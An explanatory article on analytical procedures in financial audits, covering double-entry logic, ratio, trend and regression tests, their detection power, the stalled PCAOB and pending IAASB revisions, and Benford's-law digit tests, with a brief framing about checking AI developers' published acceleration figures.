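# Analytical review in financial auditing, the frauds that passed it, and what they imply for checks on AI acceleration claims

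## What auditors test and why they compare figures

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. No firm can check every transaction of a large company, so auditors test samples and check whether reported figures fit with each other. For example, they compare this year's sales with last year's, the cost of goods with sales, and the wage bill with the number of staff. Auditors call these comparisons analytical procedures, or analytical review. They take little time and often reveal mistakes, because a mistake in one figure tends to put it out of line with the rest.

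Some large accounting frauds passed these comparisons because the people behind them also adjusted or invented the other figures. The same weakness may affect checks on AI developers, which have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. An outsider could compare those figures with the developer's computing, staffing and progress, but the reliability of that check depends a good deal on who controls the data on all three.

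### The accounts and double entry

A company reports its results mainly in two tables. The income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year. It starts from revenue (what the company earned from customers), subtracts costs, and arrives at profit. The balance sheet describes a single day, the last of the period. It lists assets (what the company owns, including money that others owe it) and liabilities (what the company owes). The difference is equity, the owners' stake:

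assets − liabilities = equity

Profit links the two tables, since every dollar of profit adds a dollar to equity.

Bookkeepers keep this equation true through double entry, which means recording each transaction in at least two accounts. Suppose an owner starts a furniture shop with $500 in cash. The shop buys a table for $60, so cash falls by $60 and stock rises by $60. It then sells the table for $100 to a customer who will pay next month. Revenue rises by $100, and so does the customer's debt to the shop, an asset called a receivable. Stock falls by $60, and that $60 becomes a cost, leaving a profit of $40. The shop now has $440 in cash and a $100 receivable. These total $540, which equals the owner's $500 plus the $40 profit.

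Suppose the owner wants to show a bank better results for the year, and the bookkeeper invents a second sale of $100. Double-entry bookkeeping doesn't prevent this, but it requires a matching entry for the $100 of added revenue. The obvious choice is another receivable on the balance sheet, from a customer who does not exist. Reported profit is now $140, and the assets include $100 that nobody will ever pay.

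The same holds for any false profit. Equity at the end of the year is equity at the start, plus profit, plus whatever the owners paid in, less whatever they took out. If the other items are right and the company overstates its profit by some amount F, it also overstates equity, and therefore assets minus liabilities, by F. Some asset is too high, some liability is too low or missing, or both, with the errors netting to F. WorldCom, an American telecoms company, overstated its assets by recording running costs as equipment. A company that records a bank loan as a sale understates its liabilities, because it has the cash but leaves out the debt.

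This rule has exceptions. If a company invents sales and equal costs, it looks bigger but its profit does not change, so its net assets need not show any trace. An owner can also pay in money and call it revenue, which keeps the false entry within equity. But the rule holds for ordinary profit inflation, and it creates a problem for the fraudster because the false receivable is still there the next year. The bookkeeper has to leave it in place, where it looks older and older, turn it into another false asset, or write it off and take the loss. Every further year of false profit adds to the false balance.

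### Misstatements and the two kinds of test

A misstatement is a reported figure or disclosure that differs from what the accounting rules require. It is fraud if someone intended it and an error if not. Both can produce the same wrong number, but someone who commits fraud, unlike someone who makes an error, usually takes steps to hide it.

Auditors look for material misstatements. Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If the auditor of a large company sets materiality at $5 million, a $20,000 mistake in the repair bills will not normally affect the opinion. Small misstatements can add up, so auditors test individual accounts against a lower figure, which international standards call performance materiality and American standards call tolerable misstatement. The auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance that the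 accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

The auditor needs evidence for assertions, the claims that management makes by putting a figure in the accounts, such as that a receivable exists or that the list of sales is complete. One way to get evidence is a test of details, which checks single items. In the furniture shop, the auditor could pick the second sale, ask for the delivery note, and wait to see whether the money arrives. The other way is an analytical procedure, in which the auditor compares the recorded figure with an expectation, the auditor's own prediction from other data. The shop's genuine sale earned 40 cents of profit per dollar of sales. With the invented sale included, the shop appears to earn 70 cents, and an auditor who expected about 40 would ask why.

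Neither kind of test is better in every case. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, gives examples in its standard *AS 2305* of where comparison works better. Unauthorised wage payments may each look fine on paper, but total salaries will be too high for the number of staff. Unrecorded sales are even harder to find by checking individual entries, because they have none. An auditor may be able to predict total sales from production statistics or the floor area of the shops, and so notice that some are missing. Where no such data exist, the standard suggests checking shipping records instead.

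### When auditors use comparisons

Auditors use analytical procedures at three points in an audit. During planning, they look for unusual figures to decide where the risks lie. During the main work, they may use comparisons, known in the standards as substantive analytical procedures, as evidence about particular accounts. Near the end, they check whether the financial statements as a whole make sense, given what they have learned.

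Auditors must compare figures in planning and in the final review, but they can choose whether to use comparisons as evidence about account balances. In the United States this arrangement goes back to Statement on Auditing Standards No. 56 of 1988, which, according to the explanatory article *Analytical Procedures*, required comparisons at those two stages and only encouraged them as evidence. The PCAOB now covers the three uses in separate standards: AS 2110 for planning, AS 2305 for evidence and AS 2810 for the final review. Under the international rules, *ISA 520*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers both evidence and the final review, while ISA 315 covers planning.

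For an ordinary account, an auditor may get evidence from comparisons, tests of details, or both. But for what the standards call a significant risk, the PCAOB considers comparisons alone unlikely to provide enough evidence.

### The premise behind the comparison

Analytical review rests on the premise that "plausible relationships among data may reasonably be expected to exist and continue" unless known conditions suggest otherwise, as the PCAOB standard AS 2305 puts it. The standard lists conditions that can change these relationships: unusual transactions or events, accounting changes, changes in the business, random fluctuation, and misstatements.

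This is a sound enough way to follow up a surprise. The auditor finds that a figure is out of line, rules out the innocent causes on the list, and is left with a probable misstatement. But auditors also use the inference in reverse, concluding that a figure is probably right because it is in line. That conclusion also assumes that a misstatement would have pushed the figure out of line.

An honest mistake usually shows up in the profit rate. A clerk who types an extra zero on one invoice, for example, raises sales but leaves the cost of goods unchanged. Fraud may not show up if the person who falsified the sales also falsified the costs. Suppose the furniture shop's bookkeeper notices the 70 per cent profit rate and, to bring it down, invents the purchase of a second table for $60 on credit, from a supplier who does not exist either.

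| | True accounts | One invented sale | Invented sale and purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of goods sold | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| Profit | $40 | $140 | $80 |
| Profit as a share of sales | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Cash | $440 | $440 | $440 |
| Customers owe the shop | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| The shop owes suppliers | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Equity | $540 | $640 | $580 |

Profit in the last column is still double the true figure, but comparing it with sales no longer shows anything wrong. To pass that comparison, the bookkeeper had to add one more invoice and overstate profit by less. The false profit of $40 is still on the balance sheet, as the false receivable of $100 less the false debt of $60. An auditor who relied on the ratio would miss it, but would find it by looking for the customer.

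A little probability makes the point more exact. The odds that the accounts contain a material misstatement, once a comparison has come out clean, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(figures fit | misstated) ÷ P(figures fit | correct)

Suppose, for illustration, that correct accounts fit the auditor's expectation 95 per cent of the time, and that accounts with a large accidental error fit 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.21, so a clean result cuts the odds of such an error to about a fifth of what they were. If somebody has chosen false figures to fit the expectation, those accounts also fit about 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is then about 1, and a clean result leaves the odds of that kind of fraud almost unchanged.

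AS 2305 tells auditors to consider whether managers could have overridden the company's controls and adjusted the accounts outside the normal closing process. Such adjustments could artificially change the relationships the auditor is studying. For this reason, according to the PCAOB, substantive analytical procedures alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud".

The main safeguard in analytical review is the quality of the data the audited figure is compared with. Before relying on a comparison, the auditor has to test the company's controls over the financial information used in it, or support the accuracy and completeness of that information in some other way. The auditor should also consider whether the data came from outside the company or inside it and, if inside, whether it came from people independent of those responsible for the figure under audit. When managers explain a difference,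 the auditor should ordinarily look for other evidence that the explanation is true. These conditions are sensible, but they are matters of degree. AS 2305 calls for data reliable enough for the level of assurance the auditor wants, but does not require any of it to come from outside the company.

### The standards and their revision

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own body, wrote AS 2305, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2003 along with the institute's other standards. The PCAOB was then a new regulator and expected to replace these standards over time, as Lynn (2024) explains in *PCAOB Proposes to Replace Outdated Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. More than two decades later, it has not replaced AS 2305.

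The board did try to replace AS 2305, voting on 12 June 2024 to propose a new version. Erica Williams, then the chair, said in *Chair Williams' Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that the main aspects of the existing standard largely resembled what first took effect in 1989. She also said the board's inspectors kept finding auditors who formed expectations too vague to test anything, and others who never decided how large a difference would call for further investigation.

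The proposal addressed both failings. According to *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, the PCAOB's page on the project, it would also have barred auditors from building an expectation from the company's own figure or from information derived from that figure, a practice the board called circular auditing. For example, an auditor who predicts annual sales from a forecast that the finance department has revised to match the ledger is comparing the ledger with itself. The ban would have prevented that, but it is less clear that it would have covered the furniture shop's invented purchase, which is a separate record with its own invoice and happens to be the right size. A companion amendment might have been more useful there. Williams said it would more explicitly require auditors to obtain outside information when an account depends on information the company received from an external source.

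Audit firms generally supported the proposal but objected to some of its most restrictive parts. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the firms, backed a modernised standard but asked the board to remove the proposed cap, set at tolerable misstatement, on the difference an auditor could accept without further evaluation. It also asked the board to drop a requirement to examine information from external sources.

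The PCAOB planned to adopt the new standard in 2025, according to an earlier agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*, but did not do so. The regulator's leadership changed, and on 5 May 2026 it published a much shorter agenda. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that the new leaders had dropped nearly all the pending projects and that the only one kept from the 2025 agenda was a project to monitor audit technology. In June the board asked the public what it should work on next. Ho's *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026) lists candidates including fraud, auditor independence and illegal acts by clients, but not analytical procedures.

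The PCAOB's agenda in *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, as of early November 2026, does not include replacing AS 2305 either. It does include a project on the auditor's responsibilities for fraud, which the staff are still planning. The board does not seem to have formally withdrawn the 2024 proposal, but in practice it has shelved it, and the 1989 text remains in force for audits of US public companies.

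The international standard is changing, though slowly. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published proposed revisions of ISA 520 and two related standards, ISA 330 on responses to risk and ISA 500 on audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December. The Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), shows that the proposals are close to the abandoned American ones. Auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement, and would have to investigate any difference above a threshold no higher than performance materiality, much the same kind of cap that the American firms had resisted. If comparisons at the planning stage gave inconsistent results, auditors would have to reconsider their risk assessment.

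Two other changes in the package are relevant to fabricated records. The board would delete a passage about auditors "accepting records and documents as genuine" from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. It would also add authenticity to the attributes that can make information reliable, alongside accuracy, completeness, credibility and absence of bias. But the AUASB notes that the draft does not require auditors to consider the authenticity of every record. Auditors would still have to decide which documents to doubt, and they have little reason to doubt any when the figures agree with each other.

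The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The board wants them to apply to periods that begin at least about 18 months after approval, so the present ISA 520 will probably govern audits of financial years that start before mid-2029.

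## Ratio and trend tests, step by step

The standards set conditions for relying on a comparison but leave most of the method to the auditor. The method dates back to at least 1935, when the American firm Haskins & Sells wrote instructions for what it called analytic review, which it revised in 1939. The firm told its staff to follow each income and expense account from month to month, compare it with earlier years, look at branches separately, compute the usual ratios and follow up every material difference. Kinney and Haynes (1990), in *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence*, reprinted the instructions and pointed out that the 1939 text never mentions asking management to explain a difference, which modern standards suggest doing.

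### The usual ratios

A handful of ratios do most of the work:

gross margin = (sales − cost of goods sold) ÷ sales

receivable days = receivables ÷ sales × 365

inventory turnover = cost of goods sold ÷ average inventory

expense ratio = expense ÷ sales

Receivable days measure how long customers take to pay, and inventory turnover is how many times a year the company sells through its stock. The expense can be any that should move with sales, such as delivery costs.

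Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a chain that sells on credit to hotels and offices. True sales this year are $104 million, and someone at head office adds $3 million of invented sales in December without inventing any matching costs.

| | Last year | This year, true | This year, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100.0m | $104.0m | $107.0m |
| Cost of goods sold | $60.0m | $62.4m | $62.4m |
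| Receivables at year end | $10.0m | $10.4m | $13.4m |
| Average inventory | $12.0m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| Delivery costs | $5.0m | $5.2m | $5.2m |
| Gross margin | 40.0% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Receivable days | 36.5 | 36.5 | 45.7 |
| Inventory turnover | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Delivery costs as a share of sales | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Receivable days rise by nine because the invented furniture sales bring in no cash. This is a useful lead, but a genuine large order delivered just before the year end would have the same effect. The gross margin moves by less than two points, which a price rise could explain. The delivery ratio hardly changes, and inventory turnover cannot change because its formula does not include sales.

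### Choosing the account and predicting it

The auditor starts by choosing an account that other data can predict. Income and expenses usually suit the method better than balance-sheet items because they build up over a period, while a balance is the position on a single day. Interest income is easy to predict from the amount lent and the interest rate. Maintenance expense is harder to predict because managers can put off repairs. The auditor also needs a reason to expect the account and the other data to be related. In AS 2305, the PCAOB warns that data sometimes appear to be related when they are not.

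The auditor next forms an expectation. For the chain's annual sales, the crudest one is last year's figure, $100 million. If sales have been growing by about 5 per cent a year, the trend gives $105 million. The auditor could instead use the ratio of the cost of goods to sales, which was 60 per cent last year. Goods cost the chain $62.4 million this year, so at the same ratio sales should be about $104 million. The auditor could also build a small model from operating data. For example, 52,000 delivered orders at an average price of $2,000 also give $104 million. A hotel's auditor can do the same with occupancy and room rates.

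Regression is the most formal method. The auditor takes the past n months, preferably ones that earlier audits have covered, and fits a straight line, sales = a + b × deliveries. For a new month with x₀ deliveries, the line gives a predicted figure ŷ = a + b × x₀. The prediction interval, the range in which the true figure should fall, is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical scatter of the past months around the line, x̄ is their average number of deliveries, and t comes from a statistical table (about 2 for a 95 per cent interval with 36 months of data). The 1 under the root allows for the new month's own scatter. The other two terms allow for uncertainty in the line, and together they grow as the new month's deliveries get further from the average. With 36 months and a scatter of $0.48 million, the interval for an ordinary month is about $1 million either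 side of the prediction.

*The Use of Analytical Procedures*, a guide from the AICPA, which also wrote AS 2305, ranks the methods by precision, meaning how close the expectation is to the correct amount. Trend analysis is the least precise because it ignores changes in the business since last year. Regression is potentially the most precise because it can use all the relevant data, and it also measures its own precision. Ratios and models built from operating data fall in between, and the models are usually more precise than the ratios.

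The word "potentially" matters because a regression can go wrong in ways that the prediction interval does not allow for. Kinney and Haynes list several: the auditor leaves out a cause, includes a variable that matched sales only by chance, or fails to notice that the relationship has changed since the base period.

### Setting the tolerance and following up

While planning the test, the auditor also decides how large a difference to accept without further investigation. This amount depends mainly on materiality. The auditor then compares the recorded figure with the expectation. If they differ by no more than that amount, the auditor accepts the recorded figure.

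If the difference is larger, the auditor investigates. According to the AICPA, the difference may come from a misstatement, the unpredictable nature of the account, or unreliable data behind the expectation. An auditor who doubts the expectation can build a better one and compare again. Otherwise the auditor looks for a plausible explanation, which in practice often means asking management.

Suppose the chain's finance director attributes the difference to a very large order that a hotel group placed in December. The auditor should corroborate this, and the AICPA lists several ways to do so. The auditor can ask the hotel group, or someone inside the company who is independent of the accounts, such as the warehouse manager. Asking a second person in accounting is normally not enough. The auditor can also look for the contract and the delivery dockets, or use the results of other tests already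 done. An explanation rarely accounts for a difference to the last dollar, so the auditor works out how much it covers and judges whether the rest is small enough to leave.

The rule is slightly firmer at the final review. AS 2305 says auditors should "ordinarily" corroborate management's answers. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, since renumbered AS 2810, omits "ordinarily" for significant unusual items and requires more work if the answers are implausible, vague or inconsistent with other evidence.

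### Monthly and annual expectations

According to AS 2305, monthly comparisons are generally more effective than annual ones, and comparisons by branch more effective than company-wide ones. For example, the furniture chain's auditor expects sales in each month to be 5 per cent above the same month last year, and tolerates a difference of $3 million for the whole year or $1.4 million for any one month.

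| | Expected sales | Recorded sales | Difference | Tolerable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November, total | $94.5m | $93.7m | −$0.8m | $1.4m in each month |
| December | $10.5m | $13.3m | +$2.8m | $1.4m |
| Whole year | $105.0m | $107.0m | +$2.0m | $3.0m |

In every month before December, recorded sales are within $0.5 million of the expectation. In December they differ from it by twice the tolerance, so the monthly comparison flags that month. The annual comparison flags nothing, because true sales were $1 million below the expectation, which offset a third of the $3 million in false sales.

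This could be luck, since in a better trading year the annual test would have caught it. To work out how often each test succeeds, suppose that the auditor's predictions miss the true figure by random amounts, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If someone overstates the account by M and the auditor tolerates a difference of T, then

chance of catching it = Φ((M − T) ÷ σ)

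chance of a false alarm = Φ(−T ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Let σ be $0.5 million for a month. If the monthly misses are independent of each other, σ for the year is 0.5 × √12, or about $1.7 million. The annual test then catches the false $3 million half the time and raises a false alarm in about 4 per cent of honest years. The monthly test catches it more than 99 per cent of the time, with at least one false alarm in about 3 per cent of honest years. If the misses move together, for instance because the auditor's growth rate is wrong, they add up over the year and the annual test does worse.

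The monthly test does better than the annual one only when the fraud is concentrated in one month. If the same $3 million is spread evenly, it adds only $0.25 million to each month, half the typical monthly prediction error. The chance that at least one month exceeds the tolerance falls to about 12 per cent, while the annual test still has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fraud. An auditor therefore needs both tests, because someone who knows that the auditor checks only monthly figures can evade the test by spreading the entries.

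### Why precision decides the power of the test

The formula gives an even chance of catching any misstatement equal to the tolerable difference, however good the expectation is, which is why the annual test came out at 50 per cent. If the tolerable difference is set at the cap that the PCAOB proposed in 2024 and the IAASB is now proposing, the test has an even chance of missing a misstatement of that size. It is more likely to catch a misstatement as large as full materiality, which is above the cap.

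To do better, the auditor has to lower the tolerance, which produces many false alarms if the expectation is poor. The next table shows the chance of catching a $3 million overstatement of annual sales when the false alarm rate is held at 5 per cent.

| Typical miss of the expectation (σ) | Tolerable difference | Chance of catching $3m |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0m | $4.9m | 26% |
| $1.5m | $2.5m | 64% |
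| $1.0m | $1.6m | 91% |
| $0.5m | $0.8m | nearly 100% |

For a 95 per cent chance, σ has to be about $0.9 million or less, which is under 1 per cent of the chain's sales. Last year's figure plus a guess at growth will seldom be that accurate. A large company's revenue is even harder to predict closely enough, because materiality is often a small share of revenue and the business is complex.

Auditors do not always see this. In *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007), auditors rated the precision of different expectations. Overall, their ratings reflected both the predictability of the account and the level of detail in the data, but when the account was less predictable, they did not reflect the level of detail.

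An experiment in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* suggests a simple remedy. Auditors who had to consider the weaknesses of a broad, company-wide comparison before calculating its result gave it less weight than auditors who went straight to the calculation. The extra step made no difference to graduate auditing students, perhaps because they knew too little about what makes an expectation precise.

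### How often the tests catch errors

Comparisons appear effective in files from real audits. In one set of 152 audits, with 281 errors that required changes to the accounts, comparisons and conversations with the client gave the first sign of a large share of the errors. In a second set, 186 audits by one of the eight big firms of the time, auditors proposed 368 adjustments. Three simple methods (comparing figures, questioning the client, and checking for a repeat of last year's errors) signalled about half of the errors.

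These files contain only the errors that auditors found. They leave out any misstatement that passed every test, so comparisons must catch a smaller share of all errors than of the errors in the files, though how much smaller is unknown. The gap is probably widest for fraud, because the person responsible is trying to hide it from auditors.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher plants the errors and so knows where they are. In 1987 Kinney took 48 months of balances from a real firm and added individually material accounting errors. He tried to detect them with a simple percentage-change rule, a statistical rule that scaled each change by the ratio's normal variation, and a rule based on the pattern across several ratios. In three of the four monthly ratios, even an error material to the year-end accounts did not cause a large change relative to the normal variation.

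The pattern was more informative and often identified the type of error. At the furniture chain, for example, invented sales would raise both receivable days and gross margin but leave inventory turnover unchanged. Overcounting year-end stock would also raise the margin, but it would lower inventory turnover and leave receivable days unchanged.

Also in 1987, Loebbecke and Steinbart simulated the comparisons of annual figures that many auditors were using at the planning stage. They concluded that in most cases these comparisons were probably not reliable enough to justify cutting back on detailed tests. A later simulation by Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, fits the arithmetic above. Noisier data lowered performance, and modelling the process behind the data in more detail seemed to make up for it.

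Kinney and Haynes quote an earlier text by Blocher and Willingham, which holds that comparisons are better at raising suspicion than at removing it. If that is right, the audit files and the simulations are compatible.

There is less evidence about present practice. In her 2024 statement on vague expectations and missing thresholds, Williams did not report how many times PCAOB inspectors had found them, but she said there was a "strong likelihood" that the auditors in such cases had too little evidence for their opinion.

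### Where the data and the explanations come from

The calculations so far assume honest data. The chain's regression predicts sales from deliveries, so if head office can change the delivery count as well as the sales figures, it can make the regression predict whatever sales it needs. Kinney and Haynes mention deliberately false data of this kind as one reason some writers insist on strong internal controls before an auditor relies on analytical tests. Those controls don't protect against managers who can override them.

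Management's explanations create a separate problem because they come after the statistical test. Kinney and Haynes give an example with 100 accounts, of which 60 are correct and 40 are overstated by the smallest amount the auditor could not tolerate. The auditor accepts an account at once only if it comes out no higher than expected, and just 5 of the 40 overstated accounts pass. The auditor investigates the rest, but in effect accepts an innocent explanation for any difference smaller than the intolerable amount, so another 15 overstated accounts pass. The risk of wrong acceptance rises from 5 in 100 audits to 20 in 100. The investigation has in effect raised the tolerance to the size of the misstatement, so an overstated account again has an even chance of passing.

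The search for an explanation is also one-sided. In another of their examples, labour costs rise unexpectedly by $10, materials become $10 cheaper, and a mistake in counting stock understates the cost of sales by $10. The total is $10 lower than expected, so the auditor looks for something that lowered costs, finds the cheaper materials and stops. The rise in labour costs would have shown that the difference was still unexplained, but the auditor had no reason to look for it. Kinney and Haynes also report an experiment by Koonce in which auditors wrote down an innocent explanation for an odd result. The auditors continued to treat it as the most likely explanation unless the experimenter explicitly asked them to argue against it.

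The recorded figure can also influence the expectation directly. An auditor who has already seen this year's unaudited sales tends to start from that number and adjust too little. Kinney and Uecker found signs of this in 1982, when they asked auditors how far a figure would have to move before they investigated. The Journal of Accountancy warned that the test becomes unreliable once unaudited amounts influence the expectation too much. The AICPA guide adds that relying only on last year's balance can bias auditors towards accepting current figures, even misstated ones.

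A fraud that has run for some years makes this worse, because last year's balance is also false. Suppose a company's true sales stay at $100 million while it reports growth of 5 per cent a year: $105 million, then $110.3 million, then $115.8 million. In the first year the recorded figure is $5 million above what past sales would predict. By the third year it fits the trend, and an auditor who expects 5 per cent growth will find no difference, although almost $16 million of the sales are false. A regression fitted to those years would reproduce the false relationship too.

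Earlier audits normally protect against bad data in the base period, as Kinney and Haynes note, but only if those audits caught the fraud. A trend test is therefore most likely to catch the fraud in the first false year. After that, receivable days are a better test. If the company has left all the false sales in receivables, the balance includes about $31 million of them by the end of the third year.

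### What comparisons add to detailed tests

Detailed tests can miss more than unrecorded sales. The Haskins & Sells manual argued that sampling leaves a considerable part of the year unexamined, while an analytical review covers all of it. Comparisons also cost little to make.

Sampling, however, can work well against invented entries. If the chain's false $3 million consists of 1,500 invoices of $2,000 each, among 52,000 real ones, a random sample of 60 invoices has about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one false one. Spreading the false invoices over the year doesn't change that chance. The auditor still has to recognise the false invoice, and tracing 60 invoices to delivery and payment takes far longer than computing a ratio, but for this kind of fraud it gives much more assurance than the annual comparison does.

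### Software that reads the whole ledger

Analysis software lets auditors examine every transaction in an account, so they no longer always have to choose between a broad comparison and a small sample. The PCAOB's research found that more firms, including smaller ones, had started using software this way over the previous decade. The board described the practice when it filed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve its standards. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors use the software mainly to identify risks, such as unusual sales to one customer or in one location. Some also use it to gather evidence, by testing every item in an account or selecting items for closer inspection. They apply it mostly to revenue and receivables, inventory, journal entries, expected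 credit losses and investments.

For the furniture chain, software could match all 53,500 invoices with delivery records and customer payments, and list the 1,500 that have neither. The size of the sample and the spread of the entries over the year would no longer matter. The same program could compare sales by day and by branch, or test the digits of every amount.

A fake invoice would still pass the match if it came with fake delivery and payment records. The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group raised the wider concern that auditors using these tools may rely too much on information the company produced.

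The rule changes address part of this. They specify what auditors should consider when investigating items the software flags, and they emphasize that data must be detailed enough for the purpose. They also spell out the auditor's duty to evaluate the reliability of information that the company received from outside and gave the auditor in electronic form. According to the PCAOB, the old version of AS 2301, one of the two main standards affected, covers only financial years that begin before 15 December 2025, so the first full-year audits under the new text are those of 2026 accounts.

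## Digit tests based on Benford's law

Software that reads every amount in a ledger can also count how often each first digit occurs, with almost no extra computation. In many real data sets, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. In 1938 the American physicist Frank Benford published first-digit counts for more than 20,000 numbers, from sources as different as river areas and street addresses, and the pattern is now named after him. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had noticed it in 1881, because the first pages of logarithm books wore out before the rest.

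Under Benford's law, the share of numbers with first digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Someone who makes up amounts may not reproduce these shares, so auditors treat a departure from them as a reason to look closer. The test has an advantage over the ratios and regressions of the previous section because the expected shares come from a logarithmic formula, not from figures that head office can falsify, such as last year's sales or the delivery count. But the formula is public, so someone inventing amounts could look up the shares and match them.

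### Where the pattern comes from

Suppose a company's sales start at $1 million and grow by 5 per cent a year. They take about 14 years to reach $2 million, but only about two years to go from $9 million to $10 million, where the first digit becomes 1 again. Growing from $1 million to $10 million takes 47 years, and the first digit is 1 for 30 per cent of that time.

The same thing happens with a set of amounts at a single date if they are spread smoothly on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. On that scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is 30.1 per cent of the distance from 1 to 10. Amounts that range over several powers of ten tend to come close to the law, because unevenness in one power of ten partly offsets unevenness in another. Invoice totals often range this widely because each is a price multiplied by a quantity. Amounts with a wide range can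 still depart from the law if they cluster.

The mathematician Theodore Hill gave a more general reason in 1995. If someone picks many distributions at random, in a way that favours no particular unit of measurement, and draws numbers from each, the combined set approaches Benford's law even when the separate distributions do not follow it. A company's ledger, which records spending on rent, screws and hotel refits, is at least roughly such a mixture.

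### The test on a ledger

The furniture chain's ledger had 52,000 genuine sales invoices and 1,500 false ones of $2,000 each. Suppose the genuine invoices run from $93 to $9,300 and follow Benford's law exactly. The auditor's software counts how many invoice amounts begin with each digit.

| First digit | Expected invoices | Recorded invoices | Difference in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
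| 1 | 16,105 | 15,654 | −0.84 |
| 2 | 9,421 | 10,657 | +2.31 |
| 3 | 6,684 | 6,497 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 5,185 | 5,039 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 4,236 | 4,117 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 3,582 | 3,481 | −0.19 |
| 7 | 3,103 | 3,016 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 2,737 | 2,660 | −0.14 |
| 9 | 2,448 | 2,379 | −0.13 |

Auditors commonly summarise such a table in one of two ways. The chi-square statistic is

χ² = Σ (recorded count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

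With nine digits, the chi-squared statistic exceeds 15.5 by chance in about 5 per cent of data sets that follow Benford's law. Here it is about 197, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The other summary is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the average of the nine differences in share, ignoring their signs. Mark Nigrini, who did most to bring the law into auditing, gives cut-offs in his book *Benford's Law* (2012). A MAD below 0.006 counts as close conformity, 0.006 to 0.012 as acceptable, 0.012 to 0.015 as marginally acceptable, and anything higher as nonconformity. The chain's MAD is 0.0051, so its ledger counts as close conformity even though it contains $3 million of false sales.

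The two results conflict because chi-square grows with the number of entries and MAD does not. If the chain had 535 invoices with the same shares, chi-square would be about 2 and would raise no concern. In a ledger with millions of lines, even harmless departures from the law produce an alarming chi-square, which is the usual argument for MAD. But MAD can wrongly flag small sets, because chance makes their digit shares vary more. For n numbers that truly follow the law, the average MAD is roughly 0.235 ÷ √n, so with fewer than about 245 numbers, that average falls in Nigrini's nonconformity range.

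The auditor learns more from the individual digits than from either summary. The excess is at 2, and counting by the first two digits narrows it down. The same formula applies, with d running from 10 to 99, so about 2.1 per cent of the invoices, or 1,134, should begin with 20. The ledger has 2,602. When the auditor sorts these by amount, 1,500 turn out to be for exactly $2,000.00. The auditor can then trace those invoices to deliveries and payments, since the digit count alone can't show whether they are fraudulent. The chain might have an honest reason for them, such as a standard bedroom set that sells for $2,000.

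### Data that should not follow the law

*The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud in Accounting Data* (Durtschi, Hillison and Pacini, 2004) describes which data suit the test. It works best on large sets of individual transactions, especially amounts that come from multiplying two figures. It does not suit assigned numbers, such as cheque numbers and postcodes, or prices set just under a threshold, such as $1.99 or $499. It is also a poor fit for accounts with a built-in minimum or maximum, and for figures that fall within a narrow range. If every salesperson at the furniture chain earns between $40,000 and $70,000, no salary can begin with 1, so the payroll fails the test even if every entry is correct.

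Nor can the test find a transaction that nobody recorded, such as a bribe paid directly to a purchasing manager.

Even suitable data can depart from the law for innocent reasons. *Benford's Law, earnings management, and accounting conservatism* examines UK listed companies from 2005 to 2012 and proposes that conservative accounting can cause departures by building a cautious bias into honest figures. Mistakes can cause departures just as fraud can, and *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* uses the term "suspicious data" for both.

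### Low base rates and false alarms

Durtschi, Hillison and Pacini describe how digit analysis helped uncover a fraud at an American medical centre. It flagged odd amounts among the refunds to insurers, and the auditors found that a financial officer was writing refund cheques to shell companies she had set up. But Durtschi and colleagues warn that because fraud is rare, most alarms will be false even when the test works fairly well.

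Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 accounts, of which 10 contain fraud. The test flags 7 of those 10, along with 5 per cent of the honest accounts, which is about 50. About one in eight of the 57 flagged accounts therefore contains fraud. This is still a large improvement on one in a hundred, and it is worthwhile if following up a flag takes little work. That may well be true when the auditor only has to check a few hundred invoices with the same leading digits. The low base rate is a bigger problem when each flag means investigating a whole company, because most of the flags are false.

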